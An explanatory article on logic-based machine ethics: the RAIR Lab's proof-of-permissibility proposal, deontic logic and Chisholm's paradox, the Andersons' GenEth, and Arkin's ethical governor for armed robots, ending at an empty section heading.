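# The RAIR Lab's logic-based machine ethics and its place in machine ethics and AI safety

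## The proposal that robots act only on what can be proved permissible

Machine ethics is research on building machines that consider ethics when deciding what to do. Since 2005 the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab, which Selmer Bringsjord leads at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, has argued that a robot should act only when there is a proof that the action is permissible. This is one of the more demanding positions in the field. Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello wrote the early papers with Bringsjord. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu joined later and led much of the work on the reasoning software. The lab's approach is *logicist*, meaning that its members represent knowledge as sentences in a formal logic and their machines decide what to do by proof from those sentences.

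Researchers in machine ethics met as a field in autumn 2005, at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired it, according to AAAI. The symposium's contents list (AAAI, 2005) includes the lab's first paper on the subject and another on "bottom-up and top-down approaches", a distinction that later writers kept. A top-down designer builds stated principles into the machine. A bottom-up designer has the machine learn right conduct from cases or experience, for instance by machine learning or artificial evolution. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Moral Machines* adds hybrids of the two. The lab takes a top-down approach, as did many others in 2005. Bill Hibbard, whose own paper the symposium had turned down, complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*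 that all but one of the papers on implementation relied on logic.

### The claim and the reasons for it

A year later, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) set out the lab's general position in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. They asked how anyone could know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would follow the principles and rules that its human overseers had chosen as its ethical code. They insisted that robots perform only actions "proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". A deontic logic has operators for what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden.

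More exactly, they wanted proof that robots take only permissible actions and perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, except where there are ties or conflicts. The second requirement is needed because a robot that never moved could satisfy the first while its patients died.

They gave three reasons for trying logic. The first is that ethicists already work this way. From Aristotle to today's bioethics textbooks, they state theories and dilemmas in declarative sentences and reason over them. Even utilitarians, who need numbers for the value of outcomes, end with a sentence about what one ought to do. This seems right about how ethicists defend a verdict, but it is a weaker guide to how a machine should reach one, since plenty of people behave well without being able to state their principles.

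Logic also has a strong record in computing, which grew out of it. That record is a reason to expect good tools, but it hardly shows that they suit ethics.

The strongest argument for the proposal concerns trust. Engineers can test software on many cases and call it trustworthy when it does well, but it could still fail on the next one. A proof that the software will behave as specified rules out such a failure, provided the proof's premises are true. People can only find out by observation whether they are, for example whether a set of formulas correctly describes a real hospital ward. The authors said they could not see a method without logic that would work, but they did not claim that every such method must fail.

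### From a code to a verdict

The 2006 method runs as follows:

1. Humans choose an ethical code. The authors express no preference among ethical theories and allow blends, such as utilitarian rules for painkiller doses beside duty-based rules for mercy killing. The code also classifies particular procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.
2. Specialists translate the code from English into formulas of some computational logic.
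3. They add non-ethical knowledge: general truths about time, events and actions (that "later than" is transitive, say) and particular facts about the workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan.
4. A theorem prover searches the combined theory for a proof. A model finder can look for a counterexample, a situation in which all the formulas hold and the conclusion fails.
5. If the automated tools reach no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and human overseers settle the question with the help of an interactive proof system.

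The authors preferred natural deduction because people have to read the proofs. In natural deduction, one makes suppositions and later discharges them, as mathematicians do. Many automated provers instead use a technique called resolution, whose output few people can follow.

Part of the original case for translating natural language into formulas no longer holds. In 2006 the authors could say that machines were unable to work directly with natural language, but language models now do so routinely. Proof still requires formulas. It is sensible for a robot to suspend action and consult humans, but a hospital robot that pauses may be withholding a drug it ought to give, so pausing can also breach the code. The method also depends on humans formulating a code. Where they cannot, the authors called their approach "impotent" and urged engineers to keep robots out of life-or-death situations.

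The lab later recast the method as "Four Steps". *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) lists these as selecting an ethical theory or theories, automating the proofs, integrating the reasoning into the robot's operating system, and installing the result in a physical robot. This version covers more of the robot's underlying system and no longer includes consulting humans. In the paper's case study, a software agent weighed conflicting reports from drones and radar on whether a former hospital held civilians. The researchers counted only the selection of a principle as complete. The proofs were partly automated, and the physical robot was unfinished because the integration with an operating system was incomplete.

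### The intensive-care example

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrated the 2006 method with two robots working overnight in a hospital intensive care unit in an imagined 2020. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot 2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, who needs very costly pain medication. Robot 1 could do wrong by ending life support without authorisation to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and Robot 2 could do wrong by delaying the medication to save the hospital money.

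Ordinary deontic logic does not represent agents, so the authors used a version that John Horty had developed and Murakami had axiomatised. It has one operator for "this agent sees to it that P" and another for "this agent ought to see to it that P". They wrote four candidate codes: a harsh utilitarian one (J), a more humane one (O), and an extension of each that covers both robots.

| Code | Robot 1 ought to | Robot 2 ought to | Does the code prove the best outcome? |
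|---|---|---|---|
| J | end life support | (no rule) | No |
| O | (no rule) | avoid delaying medication | No |
| J∗ | end life support | delay medication | No |
| O∗ | keep life support going | avoid delaying medication | Yes |

The authors ranked the four possible outcomes with plus and minus signs rather than numbers, to avoid presupposing utilitarianism. In the best outcome, life support continues and the medication arrives on time. In the second best, life support continues but the medication is delayed. In the third, life support ends but the medication arrives on time. In the worst, both patients come to harm. For each code, the system assumes that the code is in force and searches for a proof of the best outcome.

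Code O fails because it does not rule out Robot 1 ending life support. The proof for O∗ is short. O∗ includes O, so Robot 2 ought not to delay the medication, and O∗ adds that Robot 1 ought not to end life support. If both robots do as they ought, the best outcome follows.

That "if" is a premise, which the authors call a "key assumption". They stipulate that robots meet all *stringent* obligations: whenever a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, the robot does see to it that P. They also treat the obligations in the codes as stringent. Without these assumptions, O∗ yields only that the robots ought to spare both patients, which is compatible with their sparing neither. The example shows that a machine can compare codes and check what follows from them, and the lab had a working implementation. But the authors assume that a robot obeys its code, which is most of what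 a worried hospital would want established.

### Chisholm's paradox

The same paper points out that robots will work alongside humans, that humans will break their obligations, and that the two conditions do not specify what a robot should do next. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, a paper from Tufts University's human-robot interaction laboratory, agrees that this is the hard case and says the danger of manipulation is greatest when a human operator orders a robot to do something unethical.

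The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 why such cases trouble logicians. Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds to ordinary propositional logic an operator, Ought(P), for "it ought to be the case that P". It has three axiom schemas:

- A1: every tautology.
- A2: Ought(P → Q) → (Ought(P) → Ought(Q)).
- A3: Ought(P) → ¬Ought(¬P), so nothing and its opposite are both obligatory.

There are two rules of inference. From P and P → Q one may infer Q (*modus ponens*), and if P is a theorem then so is Ought(P). Now let *s* stand for "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and *t* for "Jones tells the patient he is going to do so". The first four lines are premises, and all four could easily be true together:

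1. Ought(s). Jones ought to operate.
2. Ought(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → Ought(¬t). If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. Jones does not operate.
5. Ought(s) → Ought(t), from line 2 by A2 and modus ponens.
6. Ought(t), from lines 1 and 5.
7. Ought(¬t), from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬Ought(¬t), from line 6 by A3.

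Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so under the lab's proposal a robot using SDL to reason about Jones could prove any action permissible, including those its code is meant to prevent.

Line 6 derives an obligation from other obligations, which logicians call deontic detachment, while line 7 derives one from a fact, which they call factual detachment. Many repairs restrict one or the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the proposals by what they revise: the operator, the connective, or the treatment of agents or of time. Researchers are still proposing new repairs. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats obligations as constraints that an exception can pre-empt, and its program never uses them as premises for further conclusions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025)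 instead requires the conclusions of rules about obligation to be consistent with the known facts. Deontic logic can therefore survive the paradox, but a lab that wants to use it to control robots has to choose a repair and show that it works.

### What the lab's own calculus adds

The lab chose the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), which it has developed since the 2006 paper. DCEC extends the event calculus, a formalism for events and for conditions that begin, persist and end. It adds operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, desires, intends and says at a given time.

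The RAIR Lab explains on its page about the calculus why these operators need special handling. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, one could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the detective knows Moe is the killer, so true premises would lead to a contradiction. DCEC blocks this substitution inside what an agent knows or believes.

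Its obligation operator has four places: an agent, a time, a condition and an action. In this form the third premise about Jones becomes:

Ought(jones, t₁, ¬s, ¬happens(action(jones, tell), t₂))

In English, the formula reads, "At time t₁, if the surgery does not take place, Jones is under an obligation not to tell the patient, at time t₂, that it will." Under a further rule, an agent intends an action if it has a conditional obligation to perform it, believes that it has this obligation, and believes that the condition holds. The calculus therefore includes, as a rule of inference, part of what the intensive-care example had to assume about obedient robots, though the rule does not establish that the agent carries out the action it intends.

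Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) state in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* that their DCEC operator "blocks the standard list of such contradictions, and beyond". For the list, they refer readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose *Supplement to Deontic Logic* includes Chisholm's paradox, but they do not work through the paradox themselves. Their published rules support the claim in this case, since none corresponds to A2. If one writes the second premise as a duty to tell on condition of operating, that duty does not apply when Jones does not operate, and only the duty not to tell applies. This does not prove that the whole calculus is consistent, and it does not help when two conditional duties require opposite actions and both conditions hold.

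### Whether the proofs come fast enough

The more a logic can express, the longer its proofs tend to take. Bringsjord and colleagues conceded this in 2006 but argued that ethical codes are not especially large. The code, the general truths and the local facts together would presumably total no more than four million formulas. They added that existing systems could already reason over sets of about that size quickly enough once engineers knew the domain, and that provers were getting faster every year.

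Even a short list of first-order formulas can keep a prover running indefinitely, because no procedure can determine, for every set of such formulas, whether a given conclusion follows from it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this and expect to "eventually run into efficiency issues". They are cautiously optimistic because software verification works in practice despite the same obstacle, and they suggest a library of common proof patterns as one remedy.

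Their main practical answer is a theorem prover called ShadowProver. It replaces each formula about belief or obligation with a single opaque symbol, its "shadow", and calls a first-order prover on the result. If that fails, it applies the special rules for belief and obligation to generate new formulas, and tries again. One alternative, treating "believes" and "ought" as ordinary predicates and using a fast first-order prover for everything, invites contradictions like the one about Moe. Another, encoding the entire rule system in first-order logic, is accurate but can be "excruciatingly slow". *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) presents ShadowProver's algorithm as a sketch and leaves benchmarks against other provers and proofs of soundness and completeness to future work.

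Another reply is to use the slow logic less often. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of slides by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), reproduces a layered design in which quick, shallow processing comes first, then analogy with past decisions, and DCEC only if those fail to settle the matter. That would save time. But the shallow layer determines whether a situation needs ethical deliberation, so if it fails to detect a dangerous case, the robot acts without a proof. This is hard to reconcile with the 2006 demand for a proof behind every meaningful action.

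The lab has also published timings. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes hypothetical guns guarded by an AI that locks them when firing would be wrong. In one simulation, a would-be mass shooter tries to use a rifle. The AI proves that the act is forbidden because it would deprive innocent people of the chance to pursue their goals, finds no overriding justification, and locks the weapon. In the other, police shoot an attacker to save four officers, and the AI uses the doctrine of double effect (a principle on when an action with both good and bad effects is allowed) to prove that it must not lock the gun. ShadowProver took less than a second in the rifle case and three seconds in the police case, on an Apple laptop with no special optimisation.

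The proofs are quick, but the authors call the simulations "confessedly simple". The simulations rest mainly on a four-part definition of one agent preventing another from achieving a goal, plus "a few other formulae", though the paper does not give the total. By comparison, the trolley-problem simulations of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used 38 and 39 formulas and took roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds before the checks on intention and permissibility. The 2006 estimate allowed for about a hundred thousand times as many formulas. Even in simulations this small, a three-second delay could matter, because an officer under fire would have to wait if a police weapon stayed locked until the proof was complete.

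## Choosing the ethical code: the lab and the Andersons

A proof that an action is permissible is only as good as the ethical code it starts from. The RAIR Lab leaves the choice of code to a robot's overseers and offers to formalise whichever one they choose. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, also try to supply the principles. They collect cases on which ethicists agree, and a learning program infers a principle from the ethicists' verdicts.

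### The lab's neutrality between theories

Bringsjord and colleagues favoured no ethical theory in 2006 because they wanted their technology to serve whatever preferences their readers had. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu still held this position in 2023, when they wrote *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* with Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin and Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester. By then they had worked with most of the best-known Western families of ethical theory. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018), for example, covers virtue ethics, which centres on good character.

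*The Divine-Command Approach to Robot Ethics*, a 2012 chapter by Bringsjord and Taylor, tests this neutrality. On a divine-command theory, an act is obligatory because God commands it. Few engineers would choose such a code for a hospital robot, so the chapter is good evidence that the lab's tools do not presuppose a secular theory. It is weaker evidence that the lab will put equal effort into theories its members reject, because Bringsjord says in a footnote to the 2023 paper that he personally prefers divine-command theories. Confucian ethics, which the lab was exploring in 2023, is a harder test. According to Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, it rejects the doctrine of double effect, which they had spent years formalising.

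The neutrality also has limits. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu require every usable theory to consist of declarative statements and to classify actions or states of affairs with deontic operators. This requirement excludes the view that good judgment cannot be written down as principles.

A more serious problem is that neutrality about ethical codes only shifts the choice to the ranking of outcomes. In the intensive-care example, O∗ was selected because it provably led to the best outcome, but people had stipulated which outcome was best, and nothing in the logic favours one ranking over another. They could instead have ranked first the outcome in which Robot 1 ends life support and Robot 2 delays the pain medication, on the grounds that five other patients get organs and the hospital saves money. The same search, under the same assumptions, would then have selected J∗, the harshest of the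 four codes.

Anderson and Anderson (2014) make a similar complaint in *GenEth*. They accept that work like the lab's helps to show that ethics is computable, but say it does not provide the principles an autonomous system needs. Bringsjord and colleagues could answer that they never promised to provide principles, and that accountable people ought to choose them. That is a fair answer, but it leaves a hospital with several rival theories and no help in deciding between them.

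### Prima facie duties and MedEthEx

The Andersons think no single-principle theory is adequate. Utilitarianism can justify sacrificing one person for the greater good, they write in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), and duty-based theories such as Kant's can be criticised for ignoring consequences. They follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a weightier duty overrides it in the situation. If you have promised to clean out your elderly parents' gutters today, and a friend to whom you owe a favour calls because her car has broken down, Ross could only tell you to use your intuition to decide which duty is weightier. A machine cannot do that, and the Andersons think intuition is a poor method for people too, since people tend to favour whichever duty suits them.

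The Andersons want a principle for deciding conflicts between duties. They borrow their method from John Rawls, who proposed generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the result on further cases, and revising it.

Their program MedEthEx (Medical Ethics Expert) applies this method to one dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the doctor must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons score each option from −2 (a strong violation) to +2 (a strong affirmation) on three duties: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. In one of their examples, a patient with long-standing religious objections to medication refuses an antibiotic that would probably prevent mild complications. Accepting the refusal scores +2, −1 and −1, while trying again scores −1, +1 and +1. The Andersons say medical ethicists would accept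 the refusal.

These duties and scores allow 18 combinations. The Andersons gave the program the right answers for four, and the principle it inferred gave the correct answers for the other 14. According to this principle, a doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. The Andersons believe that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in ethicists' verdicts. They took those verdicts from Buchanan and Brock's published discussion of similar cases.

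They then used the principle in EthEl, an eldercare system that they described in *Machine Ethics* (2007). EthEl decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to report to a supervisor. The program that learned the principle needed only four examples, which is impressive. But it worked within a tiny space of possibilities, and people had already turned each patient's situation into numbers.

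### How GenEth infers a principle

In MedEthEx the Andersons fixed the duties and the range of scores in advance. GenEth, their later and more general program, builds up both in a dialogue with an ethicist:

1. The ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, and then an example of it. For each action, the ethicist gives the ethically relevant *features*, such as harm or respect for autonomy, with an integer for how far each is present or absent, and marks the preferable action.
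2. For each feature, GenEth infers a *duty* to maximise or minimise it. A feature of the preferable action becomes something to maximise.
3. GenEth subtracts the duty scores of the worse action from those of the better one. The resulting list of differences is a positive *case*. Subtracting the other way round gives a negative case.
4. GenEth looks for a principle that covers every positive case and no negative one. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples.
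5. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must add a feature that distinguishes them or widen the range of scores.

A finished principle p(a₁, a₂) is true when action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂. It has the form

p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₘ ≥ v₁,ₘ) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ vₙ,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₘ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here Δd is a₁'s score on duty d minus a₂'s, and each v is a lower bound. The action must meet all the bounds in at least one clause.

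The Andersons illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. The first two cases involve three duties, in this order: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy.

In Case 1, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control has the scores (1, −1, −1), and leaving the driver in control has the scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control, so the positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). GenEth begins with a lower bound of −2 for every duty, which accepts every case, and raises the bounds until they exclude the negative case. Raising the bound for autonomy to −1 is enough.

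In Case 2 the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1), leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1), and the ethicist prefers to take control. The positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The principle from Case 1 gets this backwards, since it considers only autonomy. GenEth therefore starts again with both cases. Raising the bounds of a single clause until both negative cases fail also excludes one of the positive cases, so GenEth adds a second clause. The new principle prefers an action if

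(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1.

| Comparison | Differences | First clause | Second clause | Preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2) | met | not met | Yes |
| Case 1 reversed | (0, 0, −2) | not met | not met | No |
| Case 2: take control | (0, 2, −2) | not met | met | Yes |
| Case 2 reversed | (0, −2, 2) | not met | not met | No |

The principle gives the right answer for both cases and their reversals. After six cases, it has five clauses. One lets the car stop a driver from speeding unless doing so would fail too badly to prevent imminent harm, as it might when the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital. An engineer can trace each clause back to the cases it came from, so people can inspect the justification for the car's choice.

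The Andersons want to use such principles to sort a robot's available actions from best to worst, but sorting requires a transitive comparison, and these principles do not provide one. Take three actions that differ only in how well they keep the car in its lane, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. Under the two-case principle, the first action passes against the second and the second passes against the third, but the first fails against the third. The six-case principle has the same flaw. This does not matter when there are only two actions, as in the driving dilemma. With more than two, the order could depend on which pairs the robot compares, and the learning procedure does not rule this out.

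### What agreement with ethicists shows

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson devised an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a machine's choices with those of ethicists who face the same dilemmas. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

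The figure somewhat overstates GenEth's success. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, about 85%, and the one who disagreed most did so on a quarter of the questions. Also, 60% of the questions came from cases GenEth had trained on. Those questions show whether other ethicists share the verdicts GenEth was given, but only the remaining 40% test whether its principle extends to new cases. The Andersons expect to improve the result by rewording the questions to make the relevant features clearer, which might well raise the score without changing the principle.

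So the test is decent evidence that a short, readable principle can reproduce expert verdicts in narrow domains. It cannot show that the verdicts are correct, because five ethicists may share a mistake. It also doesn't show that a robot could apply the principle, since the robot would have to work out for itself how much each available action would cause harm or respect autonomy.

### Objections to relying on intuition

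In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to the method's reliance on ethicists' intuitions. Experiments have shown that morally irrelevant details sway people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim doubt that professional ethicists do better. They admit that their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because the review they cite compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites more direct studies, in which ethicists' judgments were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as those of lay people.

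The Andersons had argued earlier that long and deep thought about ethics produces expertise, and that ethicists agree on many questions, such as the wrongness of slavery. The second point is stronger, because irrelevant details probably sway judgments most in close cases, and the Andersons use only cases on which ethicists agree. This gives some protection against the influence of such details, but none against a bias that all the ethicists share.

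Hooker and Kim also doubt that the Andersons' scores can protect autonomy. Suppose a company could benefit ten thousand people by testifying falsely against a manager and sending her to prison. To forbid this, they argue, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. The objection would be serious for a program that added up scores, but the Andersons had proved that simple weights cannot capture how duties interact, and GenEth instead compares each duty with its own bound. Every clause of a principle could therefore require respect for autonomy, however many people would benefit. Whether GenEth would learn such a principle depends on the cases that ethicists enter.

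As an alternative, Hooker and Kim derive principles from the idea that reasons are universal. If certain reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone who has them. Let C(a) stand for agent a's reasons and A(a) for the action. A plan to do A for reasons C is ethical only if

◇P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way while those reasons still held for the agent. Stealing a watch because I want it and can get away with it fails the test, because shops would lock up their watches if everyone did this. The test is close to Kant's test of universal law, for which *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) develops its own logic.

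Kim and colleagues turn the idea into a hybrid method of value alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They use ethical theory to identify a proposition that must be true for an action to be permissible, and observation, including machine learning, to establish whether it is true. Suppose an ambulance uses its siren on every trip, emergency or not, to arrive sooner. The plan is ethical only if sirens would still work if all ambulances did the same, and researchers can ask drivers about that. The method uses people's attitudes as evidence about the world, not as the source of its principles.

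This division of labour is attractive, but intuition can still influence how the reasons are described. For example, an ambulance driver's plan to use the siren only when late for an appointment with the boss passes the test because the reason is so narrow. Hooker and Kim therefore require the stated reasons to be as general as the driver's real ones. With a robot, a programmer has to judge how general the reasons should be. Kim and colleagues also leave the choice of theory open, since they decline to argue that their duty-based tradition is better than its rivals.

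### One duty, or no principles at all

A utilitarian would do without the list of duties. Lucas and Comstock argued in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (2015) that a properly programmed machine may eventually have a single duty, to bring about enough expected welfare. Della Foresta (2020) also considers consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine what is right, the most plausible basis for a machine ethic. A machine with one duty never has to choose between duties, so it doesn't need the kind of decision principle the Andersons look for. The Andersons began with utilitarianism, since it was easy to program, but gave it up because it can violate rights and ignore what people deserve. A more careful utilitarian theory may avoid some of these results, but its defenders still have to explain how a machine should measure and compare different people's welfare.

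Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, doubt that principles can capture moral judgment. They hold that a feature that counts in favour of one action may count against another. Someone's enjoyment of an action usually counts in its favour, for example, but a torturer's enjoyment does not. If they are right, both the lab and the Andersons are looking for something that does not exist. Kim and colleagues reply that even particularists accept that people use rules in moral reasoning, and that a rule-based theory need not apply the same rule everywhere.

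GenEth can answer part of the objection. Its clauses let the importance of one duty depend on others, and an ethicist can always add a feature. But GenEth treats each feature as something to maximise or minimise, so the ethicist would have to split "enjoyment" into innocent and cruel kinds. A particularist would expect such splitting never to end. In the narrow domains where the Andersons work, it may end soon enough to be useful for something like a medication robot. The objection is more serious for the lab, whose ambitions are wider. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu simply insist that every credible ethical theory is declarative, which a particularist would deny.

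### When people cannot agree on a code

Bringsjord and colleagues would keep robots away from life-or-death situations for which no one can formulate a code. The Andersons would similarly keep machines from making decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, but their rule is stricter. They would wait for a consensus, while the lab's rule would let a hospital install a contested code, even a divine-command one, as long as its overseers could state it clearly.

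Waiting has drawbacks too. Hooker and Kim point out that a machine may have to choose, and that making no choice is itself a choice. A car that hands the wheel back to a drowsy driver, for example, has still acted. Michael Anderson suggests in *Towards Moral Machines* (2021) that when duties are closely tied and time runs out, the machine pick either one. That is sensible for a tie, but it does not help when half the ethicists are sure of one answer and half are sure of the other.

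Consensus is also hard to predict. The Andersons started with medicine partly because they thought ethicists agreed more there than elsewhere. But in their Ethical Turing Test, the most contested domain was the MedEthEx dilemma of whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. They responded that people were less likely to want an autonomous system in such a sensitive area.

### The joint paper of 2023

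In their joint paper, Nallur and three colleagues agree that people can formalise ethical reasoning well enough for many applications, and that most current systems whose decisions have ethical impact should use a formal method. They also agree that formal reasoning is not enough for now, because it is often hard to tell which principles apply in a concrete situation. Developers therefore still need to test their systems, consult the people affected, and monitor the systems after deployment. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu agreed to this only for "current" technology. They look forward to a time when only formally verified AI systems may take actions with ethical impact.

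They also present as a theorem the claim that artificial moral agents already exist. The claim follows from the lab's existing systems if any artificial agent capable of the lab's Four Steps counts as a moral agent, and if free will is understood as the AI pioneer John McCarthy understood it. Nallur and Dennis accept the inference but doubt that the definitions capture what most people mean by a moral agent.

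The disagreement that matters most for the choice of code is about the first of the Four Steps, selecting a theory. Nallur objects that several principles often apply to one situation and that people themselves waver between them. His example is a robot that lets relatives and carers see and talk to an elderly person remotely. When the person is in the bedroom, a carer's need to check on them conflicts with their wish for privacy. Nallur would have the robot follow the principle that the people immediately affected have said they prefer in such cases. Their preferences add information that an ethical theory lacks, but the carer and the elderly person may prefer different principles, and someone would have to decide whose preference counts.

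Dennis's worry remains even when everyone agrees on a theory. Under the doctrine of double effect, a machine may not intend a harmful consequence, even for a good end. A smart home that turns on the lights for a night-time evacuation also uses electricity. Unless its engineers have recorded that using electricity is harmless or unintended, the system could reason correctly and still leave the lights off. A valid proof would not reveal the mistake, so Dennis wants engineers to check how they have encoded the facts as well as the logic.

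Bringsjord and Govindarajulu report no serious misgivings about the Four Steps, but they concede that, as far as they can tell after considerable effort, the main ethical theories are pairwise inconsistent, and that they have no solution ready to recommend. This inconsistency is a problem for the blended codes that the 2006 proposal allowed. A dose large enough to relieve severe pain and shorten the patient's life could fall under both the utilitarian rules for painkillers and the duty-based rules for mercy killing. If one set made the dose obligatory and the other forbade it, the robot would face the same kind of contradiction as in Chisholm's paradox.

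## Enforcing the code in a robot: Arkin, Scheutz and the problem of brittleness

Even a robot with a consistent code needs a part that stops its other parts from breaking that code. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed such a part for armed robots. The RAIR Lab wants to build one into the robot's operating system. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University builds robots that refuse improper commands and explain why. All three approaches face the problem of brittleness, the failure of a rule-governed system when a situation, a term or a component differs from what its designers assumed.

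### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin hypothesizes that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes the main safeguard, an *ethical governor* that sits between the robot's control system and its weapons and checks every lethal response before the robot carries it out. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits.

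The governor holds a list of constraints, each of which is a prohibition or an obligation. A constraint includes its origin, a description for human readers, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, obligations only from the rules of engagement. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, has the formula

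TargetDiscriminated ∧ TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

where "discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.

Before the robot can fire, it needs authorisation for lethal force, a military need, and someone who has accepted responsibility. The attack must then pass four tests:

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No active prohibition applies.
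3. At least one active obligation applies, so the rules of engagement require the attack.
4. Some combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position keeps the expected collateral damage in proportion to the target's military importance.

If the attack is unethical, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø, or with an acceptable alternative. It also notifies the robot's planner, which can replan, and tells the operator which constraint the attack would have broken. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. Its controller ordered an attack, the default response to any identified enemy. But the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason.

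A second component, the ethical adaptor, responds to mistakes. After an attack, it compares the damage with the robot's earlier estimate and, if the result is significantly worse, adds to a variable called "guilt". As this variable rises, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first. Above a set maximum it loses them all until humans have reviewed the mission, though an operator who accepts responsibility may be able to override this. The amount of guilt is

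Guilt = a(β − θ)

Here β measures the harm done, θ is a threshold for the robot, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1 that may be lower for more important missions. The same civilian deaths can therefore restrain the robot less when the mission is more important, which is also when commanders are most tempted to accept those deaths.

The governor and the lab's 2006 method demand different things before a robot may act:

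| | Arkin's governor | The lab's 2006 method |
|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Lethal force | All meaningful actions |
| Logic | Predicate logic | Deontic logic |
| Needed before acting | No prohibition, an obligation, and proportionate damage | A proof that the action is permissible |
| Otherwise | No response or an acceptable alternative | No action; humans decide if the provers reach no verdict |

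Arkin and colleagues chose the simpler logic because the laws of war state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. They thought deontic logic was better suited to healthcare, where a robot may have to reason more deeply.

The governor is stricter than the lab's method in one way, because it allows lethal force only when an attack is obligatory as well as permitted. But it may be more lenient when information is missing. If the robot's data omits a landmark, the governor has no evidence that the prohibition applies, so it might allow the attack. The lab's robot would lack a premise it needs to prove that the attack is permitted, so it would not attack unless its code treated everything not forbidden as permitted.

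Neither approach works if the robot gets the facts wrong. Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots could tell combatants from civilians, though they admitted that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. They expected better sensors and faster processing to eventually give robots an advantage over humans. Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) say in a survey of machine ethics that Arkin's original governor was never tried on real robots. A later version ran on a robot that mediated between a patient and a healthcare adviser. The robot could detect when the patient raised their voice or stood up to leave, and could warn the adviser that the patient had previously reacted badly to a medicine.

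### The lab's ethical substrate

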